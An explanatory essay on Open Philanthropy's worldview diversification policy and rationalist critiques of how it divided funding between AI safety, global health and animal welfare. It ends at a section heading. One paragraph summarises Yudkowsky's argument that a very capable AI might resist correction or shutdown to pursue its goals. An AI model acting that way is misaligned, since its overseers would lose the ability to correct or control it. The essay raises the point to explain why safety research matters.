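# Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification and the rationalist case against it

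## Open Philanthropy, its donors and its rationalist critics

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a San Francisco organization that researches causes, recommends grants and advises wealthy donors. It directed a record of over $1 billion in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of the money comes from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple's grants pay for malaria medicine, farm animal welfare, housing reform, pandemic preparedness and work on the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

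Since 2016 Open Philanthropy has divided its money among worldviews, its term for sets of highly debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that each favor a certain kind of giving. Someone who trusts only well-measured benefits to people now alive will give differently from someone who cares most about the long-run future, and each may have good reasons. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal shares, behind each worldview the organization finds highly plausible. Some of the sharpest objections have come from the rationalists, a community that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Many of them think Open Philanthropy should have spent far more on AI, or spent the money far better.

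### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to help donors of all sizes find charities backed by strong evidence. Tuna became a business journalist in 2008 and left the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work full-time on giving away her husband's fortune. She spent about a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to fund what she was passionate about. According to a Forbes India profile of the couple, she ignored that advice because she thought donors from wealthy and healthy backgrounds who followed it would miss some of the biggest chances to help the most disadvantaged.

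GiveWell shared this indifference to favorite causes, and in 2011 it opened GiveWell Labs, a research arm free to consider any kind of giving. The Labs worked with Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Karnofsky (2017) writes in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the new project served a few very rich donors instead of many ordinary ones, and that it dropped GiveWell's requirement that programs be proven and scalable. It looked for causes that were important (they affect many individuals deeply), neglected (few others fund them) and tractable (money can bring progress), and it accepted debatable judgment calls where the possible gain was large.

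The partners renamed the project in 2014. Open Philanthropy explained at the time that "open" meant both openness to many possible causes and openness about its own work. On June 1, 2017 the project became a separate company. Karnofsky gave practical reasons, since most staff already worked on only one side. He also said that Open Philanthropy did "significantly more debatable work" than GiveWell, and that he did not want this work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. This concern for reputation, which bears on later quarrels, was part of the organization's design from its first day of independence. In this case it led to separate brands rather than a refusal to fund anything.

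For most of its history the organization served mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), though its founders had always meant it to serve other donors too. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and the figure for 2025 passed $200 million. When the organization announced its new name on November 18, 2025, it also turned its internal programs into funds that outside donors can join. The model was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, for which twelve philanthropic partners committed over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. Roughly four dollars in five still came from the founding couple in 2025, so the new name did little at first to change whose judgment counted most.

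### Who decides

Open Philanthropy's staff recommend grants, and the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, decide. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote, "We're not a foundation," and added that the organization does not ultimately control how the couple distribute their personal resources. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's research. In the early days, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna. The couple's day-to-day involvement then rose and fell. Berger warned in 2024 that it was rising again, so some decisions staff had recently made on their own would now reflect the couple's views.

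Tuna chairs the board that governs the operating company. Its other members, as listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger.

Under the donors, Karnofsky and Berger have set most of Open Philanthropy's direction. Karnofsky ran the organization from its independence and wrote much of its public reasoning. *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) credits him with worldview diversification and with leading the organization to put much more weight on global catastrophes. Berger worked on US policy and then on global health before becoming co-chief executive in 2021. Karnofsky's *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* described a split that already existed in practice, with Berger leading most of the work meant to have verifiable impact within our lifetimes and Karnofsky concentrating on the very long-run future. Berger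 became sole chief executive in July 2023, when Karnofsky turned to AI risk full-time. Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, on April 29, 2024.

The personal convictions of these few people mattered a good deal, and most of them were skeptical of the AI work at first. Tuna, interviewed for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, recalled that her heart was in global health and that she was glad others worked on AI safety, though she didn't fully feel their urgency. Her view changed as AI progress accelerated over the years, and because she trusted the colleagues closest to the subject. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that he too had doubted at first that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. Neither of them stopped the grants, which began in 2015. Who was responsible for decisions on AI depends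 on the year, so a critic who objects to one should say whether it was Karnofsky's, Berger's or the donors'.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Its members have favored work on global health, farm animals, pandemics and AI, but have often disagreed about how to rank them. Tuna shares the movement's ideas but told Forbes India that she prefers to emphasize them over the label.

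Rationalists share many habits of thought with effective altruists, and many people belong to both groups. But the rationalists started from the question of how to reason well. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, was a place to discuss how to put probabilities on uncertain claims, notice one's own biases, and decide when to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Rationalists need not give to charity, and effective altruists who work on malaria may never have read Yudkowsky. The two groups overlap most on AI risk.

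Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and within a few years he was arguing that building a machine much more intelligent than people would by default end in disaster. He reasoned that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system that could outthink its makers might resist correction, leaving them little room to learn from a first serious mistake. People would therefore have to work out how to give such a system the right goals, known as the value alignment problem, before they built it, and almost nobody was working on this. In his view, the number of lives at stake, including those of people not yet born, made the work a priority even if the machine was decades away.

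Karnofsky came across the idea in 2007 and was not convinced. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he doubted it because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain, possibly the difference between a tool, which only answers or assists, and an agent, which acts on its own toward a goal. He also gave little weight to a group within effective altruism that reached "very unusual conclusions based on seemingly simple logic" without deep investigation. He did not name its members, but the description fits many rationalists.

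By 2016 Holden Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk. He had taken experts' silence on the subject for informed disagreement, but as he got to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise and that the silence was closer to inattention. He now thought effective altruists had been early and right to raise the issue, and he called his change of mind a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on it. This public admission is the background to much of the later bitterness, and some of the people he had once discounted came to think that he and the organization had learned only part of the lesson.

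### Expected value and the next dollar

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor has $100 million and could spend all of it on malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved, or 200 lives per $1 million. The donor could instead fund research to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people. The research field already has $10 million, and another $1 million would raise the chance of preventing the catastrophe by one percentage point. That $1 million would most likely achieve nothing, but its expected value is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 lives, five times that of spending it on nets.

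The research should not necessarily get everything, because returns diminish. The best projects usually get funded first, so each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Berger says that his staff assume logarithmic returns where they lack clear data. Total value then grows as *k* × ln(*x*), where *x* is the money in the field and *k* measures how promising the field is. The next dollar adds *k*/*x*, which halves whenever the field's funding doubles.

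| Money already in the research field | Added chance of success from the next $1 million | Expected lives saved by that $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| $20 million | 0.5% | 500 |
| $50 million | 0.2% | 200 |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 100 |

The donor should fund research until the field has $50 million, when another million would do no more good there than if spent on nets. That takes $40 million, and the other $60 million goes to nets. This split saves about 28,000 lives in expectation, compared with 24,000 if all the money goes to research and 20,000 if it all goes to nets.

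A new grant should be judged by its marginal effect, meaning what the next dollar spent would achieve. Across the donor's $40 million, research saves about 400 lives per million dollars on average, twice the figure for nets. But by the end the next million saves only 200 lives, so a fundraiser who quoted the average would mislead the donor about what a new grant could do.

In his letter, Berger calls this "marginalist" thinking. If an additional dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, the organization should move money there until the difference disappears. He applied the same logic in late 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended the Future Fund, a large supporter of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars over time. Its loss cut the money Berger expected in the field by more than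 half, which, assuming logarithmic returns, more than doubled the value of each remaining marginal dollar. For global health, the organization sets a minimum, or "bar." Since its assets fell in 2022, a dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This works out to about $50 per extra year of healthy life.

The example shows that a donor can divide money between causes without a theory of worldviews. Even a donor who cares only about expected value will do so once the better cause has received enough. A donor who follows worldview diversification is also willing to keep funding nets while the next dollar of research still scores higher on their best estimate. If the catastrophe would kill a million people instead of 100,000, research would beat nets until the field held $500 million. A donor with $100 million who only maximized expected value would then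 buy no nets, while one who diversified across worldviews might still buy some. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy tries to equalize marginal returns within cause areas and "sometimes" across them. Much of the argument is about whether it should do so across cause areas only sometimes.

### Three complaints that run together

One complaint is that Open Philanthropy gave too little money to AI safety. It assumes that another dollar there would have done more good than the last dollar spent on global health, animals or housing. A person can accept every forecast that Open Philanthropy's staff produced and still make this complaint, because reducing even a modest chance of extinction has a very large expected value. Evidence that the field had too few good people and projects to use more money would weaken the complaint.

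Yudkowsky's own recent complaint is mainly about what Open Philanthropy believed about AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published on LessWrong in December 2025, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had bad timelines, meaning estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive, and put the chance of ruin far too low. He argued that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that the people who held them promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples include a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then on the organization's staff, which put the median arrival of human-level AI about thirty years away. He presented all this as his recollection and invited readers to contradict it before he built a larger argument on it.

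If he is right, a larger AI budget would not have fixed the problem. More money under the same beliefs could have paid for more of the wrong work, and might have strengthened the views he thinks did harm. The complaints about beliefs and about the amount spent are related, because a funder who expects AI to arrive late and thinks it fairly safe will also see less reason to spend on it now. But the amount can be tested against grant totals and the supply of projects, while testing the charge about beliefs requires comparing forecasts with events and finding some evidence that the forecasts influenced the grants.

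A separate complaint is that the funder avoided people, topics or projects that might harm its reputation, whatever their expected value. This complaint became prominent in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of areas, including some that rationalists valued. Good Ventures gave another reason for the exits, writing that it had taken on too many strategies for its leaders to engage with properly. It added that the exits came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. A growing AI budget does not answer the complaint, because concern for reputation could narrow the range of AI work that gets funded even while the total rises. The small sums involved do not answer it either if no other large donor would support the projects that were cut.

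Open Philanthropy's critics hold differing views, so each objection is best read as its author's own. Michael Dickens, an effective altruist writer, made one of the early cases against spreading money widely in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*. His worked example did not involve AI. He thought that Open Philanthropy should put $100 million a year into animal advocacy before it made any grants on criminal justice reform. Like the AI-focused critics, he thinks a donor should fully fund the best cause first, but he chooses a different cause. Other effective altruists accept the division among worldviews and object only to particular grants or decisions to leave a cause. On LessWrong, people can agree with Yudkowsky's complaint about forecasts without sharing his view of how near ruin is.

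## Why Open Philanthropy chose to support several worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a large donor who is unsure which worldview is right can often do more good by supporting several than by betting on one. He also thought that people with different values would agree to share money this way if none of them knew who would end up rich, and that working in many causes helps an organization learn. Before making these arguments, he set out the case for backing a single best guess.

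### Hens and malaria nets

The case against diversification starts from how much causes seem to differ in the good they do per dollar. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that each hen's life was 25% better for two years, which is worth half a year of hen life. A year of hen life therefore cost about one cent. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. If a year of hen life counts as much as a year of human life, the campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

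Few people value hens that highly, but if a human year is worth 100 hen-years, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good. The two uses of money do equal good only if a human year is worth 10,000 hen-years, and a donor who gives hens no moral weight will think the campaigns did no good. Karnofsky thought the true exchange rate was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two are about equally good. He expected similar gaps elsewhere, for example between preventing global catastrophes and improving government policy, though he found those harder to quantify.

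A donor with perfect information would probably find that one worldview guides giving far better than the others. A donor without it can still bet on one. If a worldview would be 10,000 times as good as the rest were it correct, even a 1% chance that it is correct makes it worth 100 times as much in expectation. The money would most likely achieve nothing, but Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy aims to be risk neutral, so it cares about the expected amount of good and accepts the chance of doing none. Philanthropists also don't face the added harm of bankruptcy, which makes losing everything worse for an investor than failing to profit.

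Because of this commitment, Karnofsky needed an argument for diversification that works for someone indifferent to risk. That ruled out two easier starting points, both used in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about a donor who doesn't know how much good a dollar does in each cause. The essay derives diversification from a minimax rule, under which the donor picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and uses simulations to explore what a risk-averse donor would do.

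The gap between causes can also change, as it did for hens. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, wrote in 2023 that the 200-hen figure came from a quick calculation based on the first successes of several US campaigns. Open Philanthropy had since funded many of the strongest opportunities, and those left were considerably weaker. She was answering a critic who had rated animal grants about 1,000 times as effective as grants to help people. Her staff estimated that the gap for the next dollar was within a factor of ten, which they thought well within the margin of error. Their estimate was lower partly because the remaining opportunities were weaker and partly because they gave less weight to animals' welfare. Oehlsen would not share precise numbers because her staff were highly uncertain about them, so outsiders could not check the estimate.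 The critic replied a year later, in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, that most of those who disputed the original figures still put animal welfare ahead of global health.

### When spreading money does more good

Karnofsky's argument against concentrating on one worldview applies when a donor finds several highly plausible and returns to spending on any one of them fall sharply. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over about a decade, could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, help the field grow and attract other funders. He guessed that beyond that level, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He called this a rough way to quantify an intuition and made an exception for causes such as cash transfers to the global poor, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns.

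Karnofsky worked through an example with ten worldviews. A certain sum does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. A donor with ten times that sum can split it equally among them, which yields 5 + 9 = 14 units. If the donor puts everything into the best worldview, ten times the money does only twice the good, or 10 units. Spreading the money does 40% more good, even though the donor knows which worldview is best. The two strategies tie at 18 units when the best worldview is 9 times as good as the others.

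Equal shares are still not the best division. Karnofsky gave no formula, but his assumption holds if the good done is proportional to the money raised to the power 0.301. In that case, the best division is the one where the next dollar would do the same amount of good in every worldview, which happens when each worldview's share is proportional to its quality raised to the power 1.43. If one worldview is 5 times as good as each of nine others, it should get 10 times as much money as each of them, or about 53% of the total.

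| How many times as good the best worldview is | Good done by ten equal shares | Good done by backing only the best | Good done by the ideal split | Best worldview's share in the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 100 | 109 | 200 | 201.7 | 99% |

At a 100-fold gap in expected value, the ideal split does less than 1% more good than backing the best worldview alone, and an equal split loses almost half of the possible good. Karnofsky conceded the point in general terms, writing that the argument for diversification holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that a gap of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

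The number of worldviews also matters. By 2018, when Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's next steps in a post, he thought the main choice was among three: judging grants by their effect on the long-term future, by near-term benefits to people, or by near-term benefits to people and animals. If one of three worldviews is 5 times as good as the other two, then under the same curve, splitting the money equally does almost exactly as much good as giving it all to the best one, and the ideal share for the best one is 83%. Much of the advantage in the 2016 example came from assuming nine other places to put the money.

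Karnofsky also allowed for mistakes in the estimates. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, unknown to the donor, is actually worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money yields at least 1,008 units because the donor is sure to have funded the worldview worth 1,000. Backing the apparent best yields about 208 units on average because it has only a one-in-ten chance of being that worldview. Spreading therefore yields nearly 5 times as much, up from 1.4 times.

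This happens because the mistakes almost erase the gap between the worldviews. With equal shares, the apparent best is now worth 104 units in expectation and each of the others about 101, so diminishing returns favor spreading the money. But the example assumes that the huge surprise is equally likely in any worldview. Someone who thinks the largest payoffs lie mainly in the long-run future will reject this assumption, and can accept all of Karnofsky's uncertainty while still wanting to concentrate. The argument depends on how far apart the worldviews are and how quickly returns fall in each, both of which a funder can keep estimating. Evidence that a field such as AI safety could use far more money than Karnofsky guessed would weaken it.

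### Cluster thinking

The gap in Karnofsky's example is a factor of 5, while his own calculation for hens produced gaps of 100 to 10,000. He knew that some people would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the value would be so great if they were right. Karnofsky answered that he was also uncertain about his way of modeling expected value, and that he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark." He said this judgment was hard to model formally but was probably something like cluster thinking.

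Karnofsky had explained cluster thinking two years earlier in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, combines the guesses in a single model and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusion from each by how much they trust that perspective. An uncertain perspective can have only limited influence, however large the numbers it produces. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

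He illustrated the difference with a choice between two charities, one that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might improve the odds of space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then reduces the estimates for various doubts. The vaccine estimate falls by half twice, to a quarter of its original size. The space estimate falls by 95%, then 75%, then 80%, then 95% again, to one part in 8,000. The sequence thinker still chooses the research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, as it easily could be if it counts everyone who might one day live in space. The cluster thinker considers the same facts but treats the enormous estimate as one weak point for the research. This thinker chooses the vaccines because expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the record of similar charities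 all favor them.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for expecting better decisions from this approach was that a single wrong estimate can badly distort a calculation that combines many. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's ten conditions for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, to be worth buying. Hanson thought each had a probability of 50% to 80%. If each is 65% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 1 in 74. If the true probability of just one is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 5 million.

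He also observed that successful forecasters usually combine several models and let none of them dominate. If one model's answer differed from the others by a factor of 10 billion, that model would probably contain a coding error. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value should distrust the calculation, however large the result. Adjusting the numbers would not help much, because the person would still be drunk when choosing the adjustments.

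Some of this has a good statistical basis. When a donor picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, so a careful donor will shrink it toward what is normal for a charity. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy the estimate is and how common very good opportunities are, and it need not reduce a 10,000-fold gap to a fivefold one. A cap that treats a claimed 10-fold advantage the same as a claimed 100,000-fold one discards information about the stakes. If the larger claim has even a modest chance of being roughly right, ignoring its size can be a very serious mistake.

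Karnofsky did not think cluster thinking was always better. He wrote that the world needs more sequence thinking than it has, because a chain of explicit reasoning can overturn conventional wisdom and lets other people find its mistakes. He admitted that he had at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including effective altruists' views about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. They had looked to him like naive chains of logic until he learned how much research had gone into them. Rationalists say something similar went wrong with AI, although Karnofsky's remedy was to study an argument until it became trustworthy, and many rationalists would have acted on it sooner.

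Changing a cluster thinker's mind requires reducing the uncertainty in an argument, not just showing that it contains no obvious error. This makes the approach sensitive to new evidence. Once Karnofsky stopped reading AI experts' silence as informed disagreement, his own method required him to give the remaining arguments more weight. A cluster thinker who never revised those weights would be using doubt as a permanent excuse. The approach lasted at Open Philanthropy as a general attitude to strange conclusions. *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Eevee, 2021) summarizes a 2021 interview in which Cotra, a staff member, discussed the difficulty of taking big ideas seriously without staking everything on philosophical arguments that might turn out to be wrong.

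### Two ways to count a hen

The arguments from diminishing returns and cluster thinking work only if a donor can at least roughly compare what different worldviews achieve. In 2018 Karnofsky argued that sometimes there may be no common unit for comparing them. His Open Philanthropy post contrasted an animal-inclusive view, on which most relevant animals matter at least 1% as much as a person, with a human-centric view, on which they don't matter at all. He showed that a donor who gives each view a 50% chance can reach opposite conclusions depending on which unit they hold fixed.

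Method A fixes the value of improving one human life and measures the value of the same improvement to a chicken's life against it. Method B does the reverse, fixing the value of improving the chicken's life. On the human-centric view, improving a human life has an astronomical value under Method B, represented here as one billion.

| | If the animal-inclusive view is right (50%) | If the human-centric view is right (50%) | Expected value |
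|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: value of a chicken, in humans | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Method B: value of a human, in chickens | 100 | 1 billion | about 500 million |

Suppose a donor must choose between a grant that helps 1,000 people and one that helps 300,000 chickens by the same amount each. Method A values the chickens at 1,500 people, so the donor should help the chickens. Method B values the people at about 500 billion chickens, so the donor should help the people. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the human-centric view contributes a zero under Method A, which can at most halve the average, and a huge number under Method B, which dominates it. Philosophers and effective altruists call this the two envelopes problem, after an older puzzle in which treating the amount in either envelope as fixed makes the other seem better.

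Under Method A, even a 10% chance that the animal-inclusive view is right gives a chicken 0.1% of a person's value, and at 2016 prices hen campaigns would then do 10 times as much good as malaria nets. At a 1% chance, the two would do equal good. Karnofsky found Method A more intuitive because it implies that more value is at stake in the world under the animal-inclusive view. But he found no clear principle for choosing it over Method B, and he suggested that the two views might be incommensurable, meaning that there is no conversion rate between their units.

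In a footnote, he limited the claim to doubt about morality or method. He thought ordinary expected value could handle doubt about whether animals are conscious, because that is doubt about a fact. Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, used the same distinction to argue for a version of Method A. We know directly how bad our own pain is, and we wouldn't think it mattered less if we learned that the brain had fewer neurons than we had believed. When we wonder how much a chicken matters, we are mostly wondering how far it has whatever makes our own experiences matter. On this account, it is natural to hold the human unit fixed, because the uncertainty is mostly about chickens.

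St. Jules identified cases where this doesn't work. A person may be unsure how to compare two kinds of human good, such as relief from pain and the satisfaction of a considered wish. If one is equally likely to matter twice or half as much as the other, then fixing the value of either makes the other worth 1.25 times as much in expectation, so the problem returns among human goods. He proposed calculating separately with each good as the reference point, then using some other procedure, such as a negotiation between the reference points, to decide.

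In the discussion where Oehlsen defended Open Philanthropy's figures, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to any method that fixes the value of the larger mind. Suppose moral importance might scale with the amount of computation a brain does, so that an elephant might matter millions of times as much as a fruit fly. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, this theory gives the fly a value near zero, which has little effect on the fly's average value even if the theory is very likely. That average then depends on the theories that give flies more weight, and vast numbers of flies will outweigh the elephants. Shulman pointed out that the same reasoning would let thermostats outweigh insects. Even so, he thought extra money for animal welfare did more good than Open Philanthropy's other grants in global health and wellbeing, mainly because so few other donors support it.

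Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to the long-term future. Someone who cares most about it must decide how much a large, happy civilization that would otherwise never exist is worth compared with better lives for people who will exist anyway. St. Jules found the case for a fixed unit less compelling here because the competing views may rest on fundamentally different kinds of value, which makes the argument from incommensurability stronger for preventing extinction than for helping hens.

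Incommensurability becomes a weaker reason to divide money between malaria nets and AI safety as the danger from AI becomes larger and nearer. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2018 that work on global catastrophes could be worth funding for the sake of people now alive, if it reduced the risk enough. A donor who expects AI to threaten everyone within a few decades can compare the two causes by the number of living people each would save, without a theory about future generations.

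Karnofsky also argued that many people who favor well-measured help for the living do so because they distrust speculative calculations. Testing that distrust with a speculative calculation relies on the method they reject, which he called begging the question. This is a real difficulty, but a donor who gives speculative arguments a fixed share of funding has also judged how far to trust them. Karnofsky himself called an equal split between worldviews a "blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty," and expected to end up with a compromise between treating them as comparable and treating them as incommensurable.

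A donor with no common unit for different kinds of good can still be inconsistent. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that fixed yearly budgets can imply different exchange rates between causes in different years. In that case, he wrote, the donor could produce more of both kinds of good by moving money from one cause to the other in the first year and in the opposite direction in the second.

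### An agreement before the lottery

If worldviews have no common unit, a donor might think of them as people with different values who have to share money fairly. Karnofsky imagined such people negotiating before any of them knew how much money they would have. He compared this with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose fair rules without knowing their own place in society, though he noted that his version was different. The negotiators might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more money than the others must spend some of it on what each of them cares about most, up to the point of diminishing returns.

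Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a shorter version for general readers, compares this to friends with lottery tickets who might agree that the winner will spend some of the money on things each of them wants. The foundation described spreading its giving as the ethical thing to do, because it honored an agreement the donors would have made before they knew how much money they would have.

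Suppose ten friends each favor a different cause, and one of them will win the whole fortune. By Karnofsky's figures for diminishing returns, spending all the money on one cause does 2 units of good for it, while spending a tenth does 1 unit. A winner who shares therefore achieves half as much by their own standards, which is the 50% loss Karnofsky mentions. Before the draw, however, each friend has a one-in-ten chance of getting 2 units without the agreement, worth 0.2 on average. With the agreement, each is certain of 1 unit, five times as much.

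Nobody compares one friend's cause with another's, so the size of the gap between worldviews doesn't matter, and the argument is much harder to defeat with large numbers about the far future. It still depends heavily on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, a friend without an agreement would have a one-in-ten chance of 10 units. That is worth 1 unit on average, the same as the agreement provides, so a risk-neutral friend would have no reason to sign.

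The result also depends on who takes part. If the group includes three people with slightly different concerns for the long-run future and one who cares about animals, the long-run future will get three of the four shares. Karnofsky said that he used "people" for simplicity and could imagine including the value systems of animals, but he did not say how to choose the participants. A critic might add that nobody made this agreement, so someone who believes one cause is far more important than the rest has no duty to honor it. Sharing could still be reasonable out of respect for other people's values, but not everyone will accept that moral commitment.

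The agreement also makes sense only between people whose values differ. Two donors who both want to save as many lives as possible, and disagree only about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, already measure a grant's value the same way, so they would do better to compare evidence than to promise each other a share of the money. Much of the dispute between Open Philanthropy and its rationalist critics is also about facts, namely how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

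Together, the two main arguments for spreading money across worldviews cover most cases. Diminishing returns favor it when a donor can compare worldviews and finds them similarly good, and the imagined agreement favors it when the donor cannot compare them. Neither argument supports it when the donor can compare them and finds one to be hundreds of times better than the rest. Many of the critics who want more money for AI believe they are in that position.

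### What a funder gains from working in many causes

Karnofsky also listed benefits that don't depend on which worldview is right. The most important is option value, the ability to change course later. Hiring good staff and getting to know a field take years. He thought it very possible that within ten years one worldview would look much stronger than the others, and that it wouldn't be the one he favored at the time. A funder with staff already working in the areas that worldview favors could increase its grants there quickly.

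Option value is a good reason to keep a program in each promising cause, but a weak one for giving each a large share of the money. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, and expected the benefit of adding more staff to diminish rapidly. A funder could keep most of its options open with small teams and modest grants. Option value also shrinks as the big questions get answered, and it is worth little if a decision can't wait.

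Open Philanthropy chose some of its early causes partly as experiments. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that the organization had wanted to try a few kinds of philanthropy and get a feel for each. Criminal justice reform appealed to him partly because he thought it politically winnable. In such a cause, a funder can see within a few years whether its grants are working, while a funder trying to prevent a rare catastrophe may never find out. He also said that the choice of causes had depended on whether the organization could find the right person to lead the work, so its mix of causes partly reflects who was available to hire.

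Working in several causes also helps a funder judge how well it is doing. If each of ten causes has an independent 10% chance of a major success, a funder that supports only one will probably see no success, whether or not its judgment is good. A funder that supports all ten has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one, so seeing none would be some evidence that its judgment is poor. Karnofsky cautioned that this benefit was limited, because ten is still a small number of bets and all of them depend on the same people's reasoning.

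Karnofsky also thought that supporting several worldviews would help Open Philanthropy's relations with donors, staff and the public. Donors who disagreed with its best guess could still use its research, and the outside money that Coefficient Giving later attracted to its lead exposure fund suggests that this was realistic. He expected staff to find the work more interesting and more kinds of people to want to join. Journalists and other casual observers sometimes questioned the organization's motives, and he thought they would understand its values better if some of its causes were easy to appreciate. He considered this a possible long-term benefit to its "brand and credibility."

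A risk-neutral donor can count these effects, including reputation, as part of a grant's expected value. But they are hard to measure, and a funder that already prefers a respectable portfolio can easily overstate them. They also don't grow in proportion to spending. A funder that gives $20 million a year to a popular cause probably doesn't become twice as credible by giving $40 million. In 2018 Karnofsky worried that putting everything into animal causes would make the organization's hopes of influencing other philanthropists depend on a few very small fields. He had a similar concern about putting everything into the long-term future, where most of the impact would be unobservable. Both are good reasons not to put all the money into one cause, but they don't determine whether the favored cause should get 50% or 90%.

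### Who should not diversify

Karnofsky recommended diversification for relatively large funders that could transform several causes, but not for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. A donor of that size can give everything to one cause without noticeably lowering the value of the next dollar, so the main argument for diversifying doesn't apply. Most of the practical benefits also apply to organizations that are public and have many staff, not to individual donors.

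Open Philanthropy's finances in 2016 let it support several worldviews without giving up much. It funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, and it compared grants with cash transfers where it could. It accepted "reasonably strong" opportunities in especially promising or neglected causes, but required very strong ones in other causes. Karnofsky wrote that the organization had enough money to make every grant that met these standards. So long as this held, a grant for malaria nets did not take money from an AI project that staff wanted to fund. The policy required larger sacrifices once there were more worthwhile projects than money to fund them, as happened after the organization's assets fell in 2022 and it had to raise its bar.

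Karnofsky also exempted anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Critics such as Yudkowsky, who are confident that preventing an AI catastrophe matters most, can therefore accept the whole essay and conclude that it doesn't apply to them. They dispute whether Open Philanthropy should have been so uncertain, given the evidence it had. Karnofsky's main reason for uncertainty was that intelligent, reasonable people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. That is some evidence, but its strength depends on how carefully those people had considered the arguments, and the silence of AI experts had already misled him once.

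## How the money was divided, and the objection that fixed shares waste it

Karnofsky's 2016 essay left open how much money each worldview should get, and he gave a tentative answer in a January 2018 post for Open Philanthropy. Until then the organization had tried to compare every grant with the good that the last dollar it ever spent would do. If a grant would do more good per dollar than that, it was worth making now. Otherwise it was better to save the money. Karnofsky expected this "default approach" to put nearly everything behind a single worldview. He proposed instead to divide the capital into buckets and have staff judge the grants in each bucket by the standards of one worldview.

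### Three worldviews, three standards

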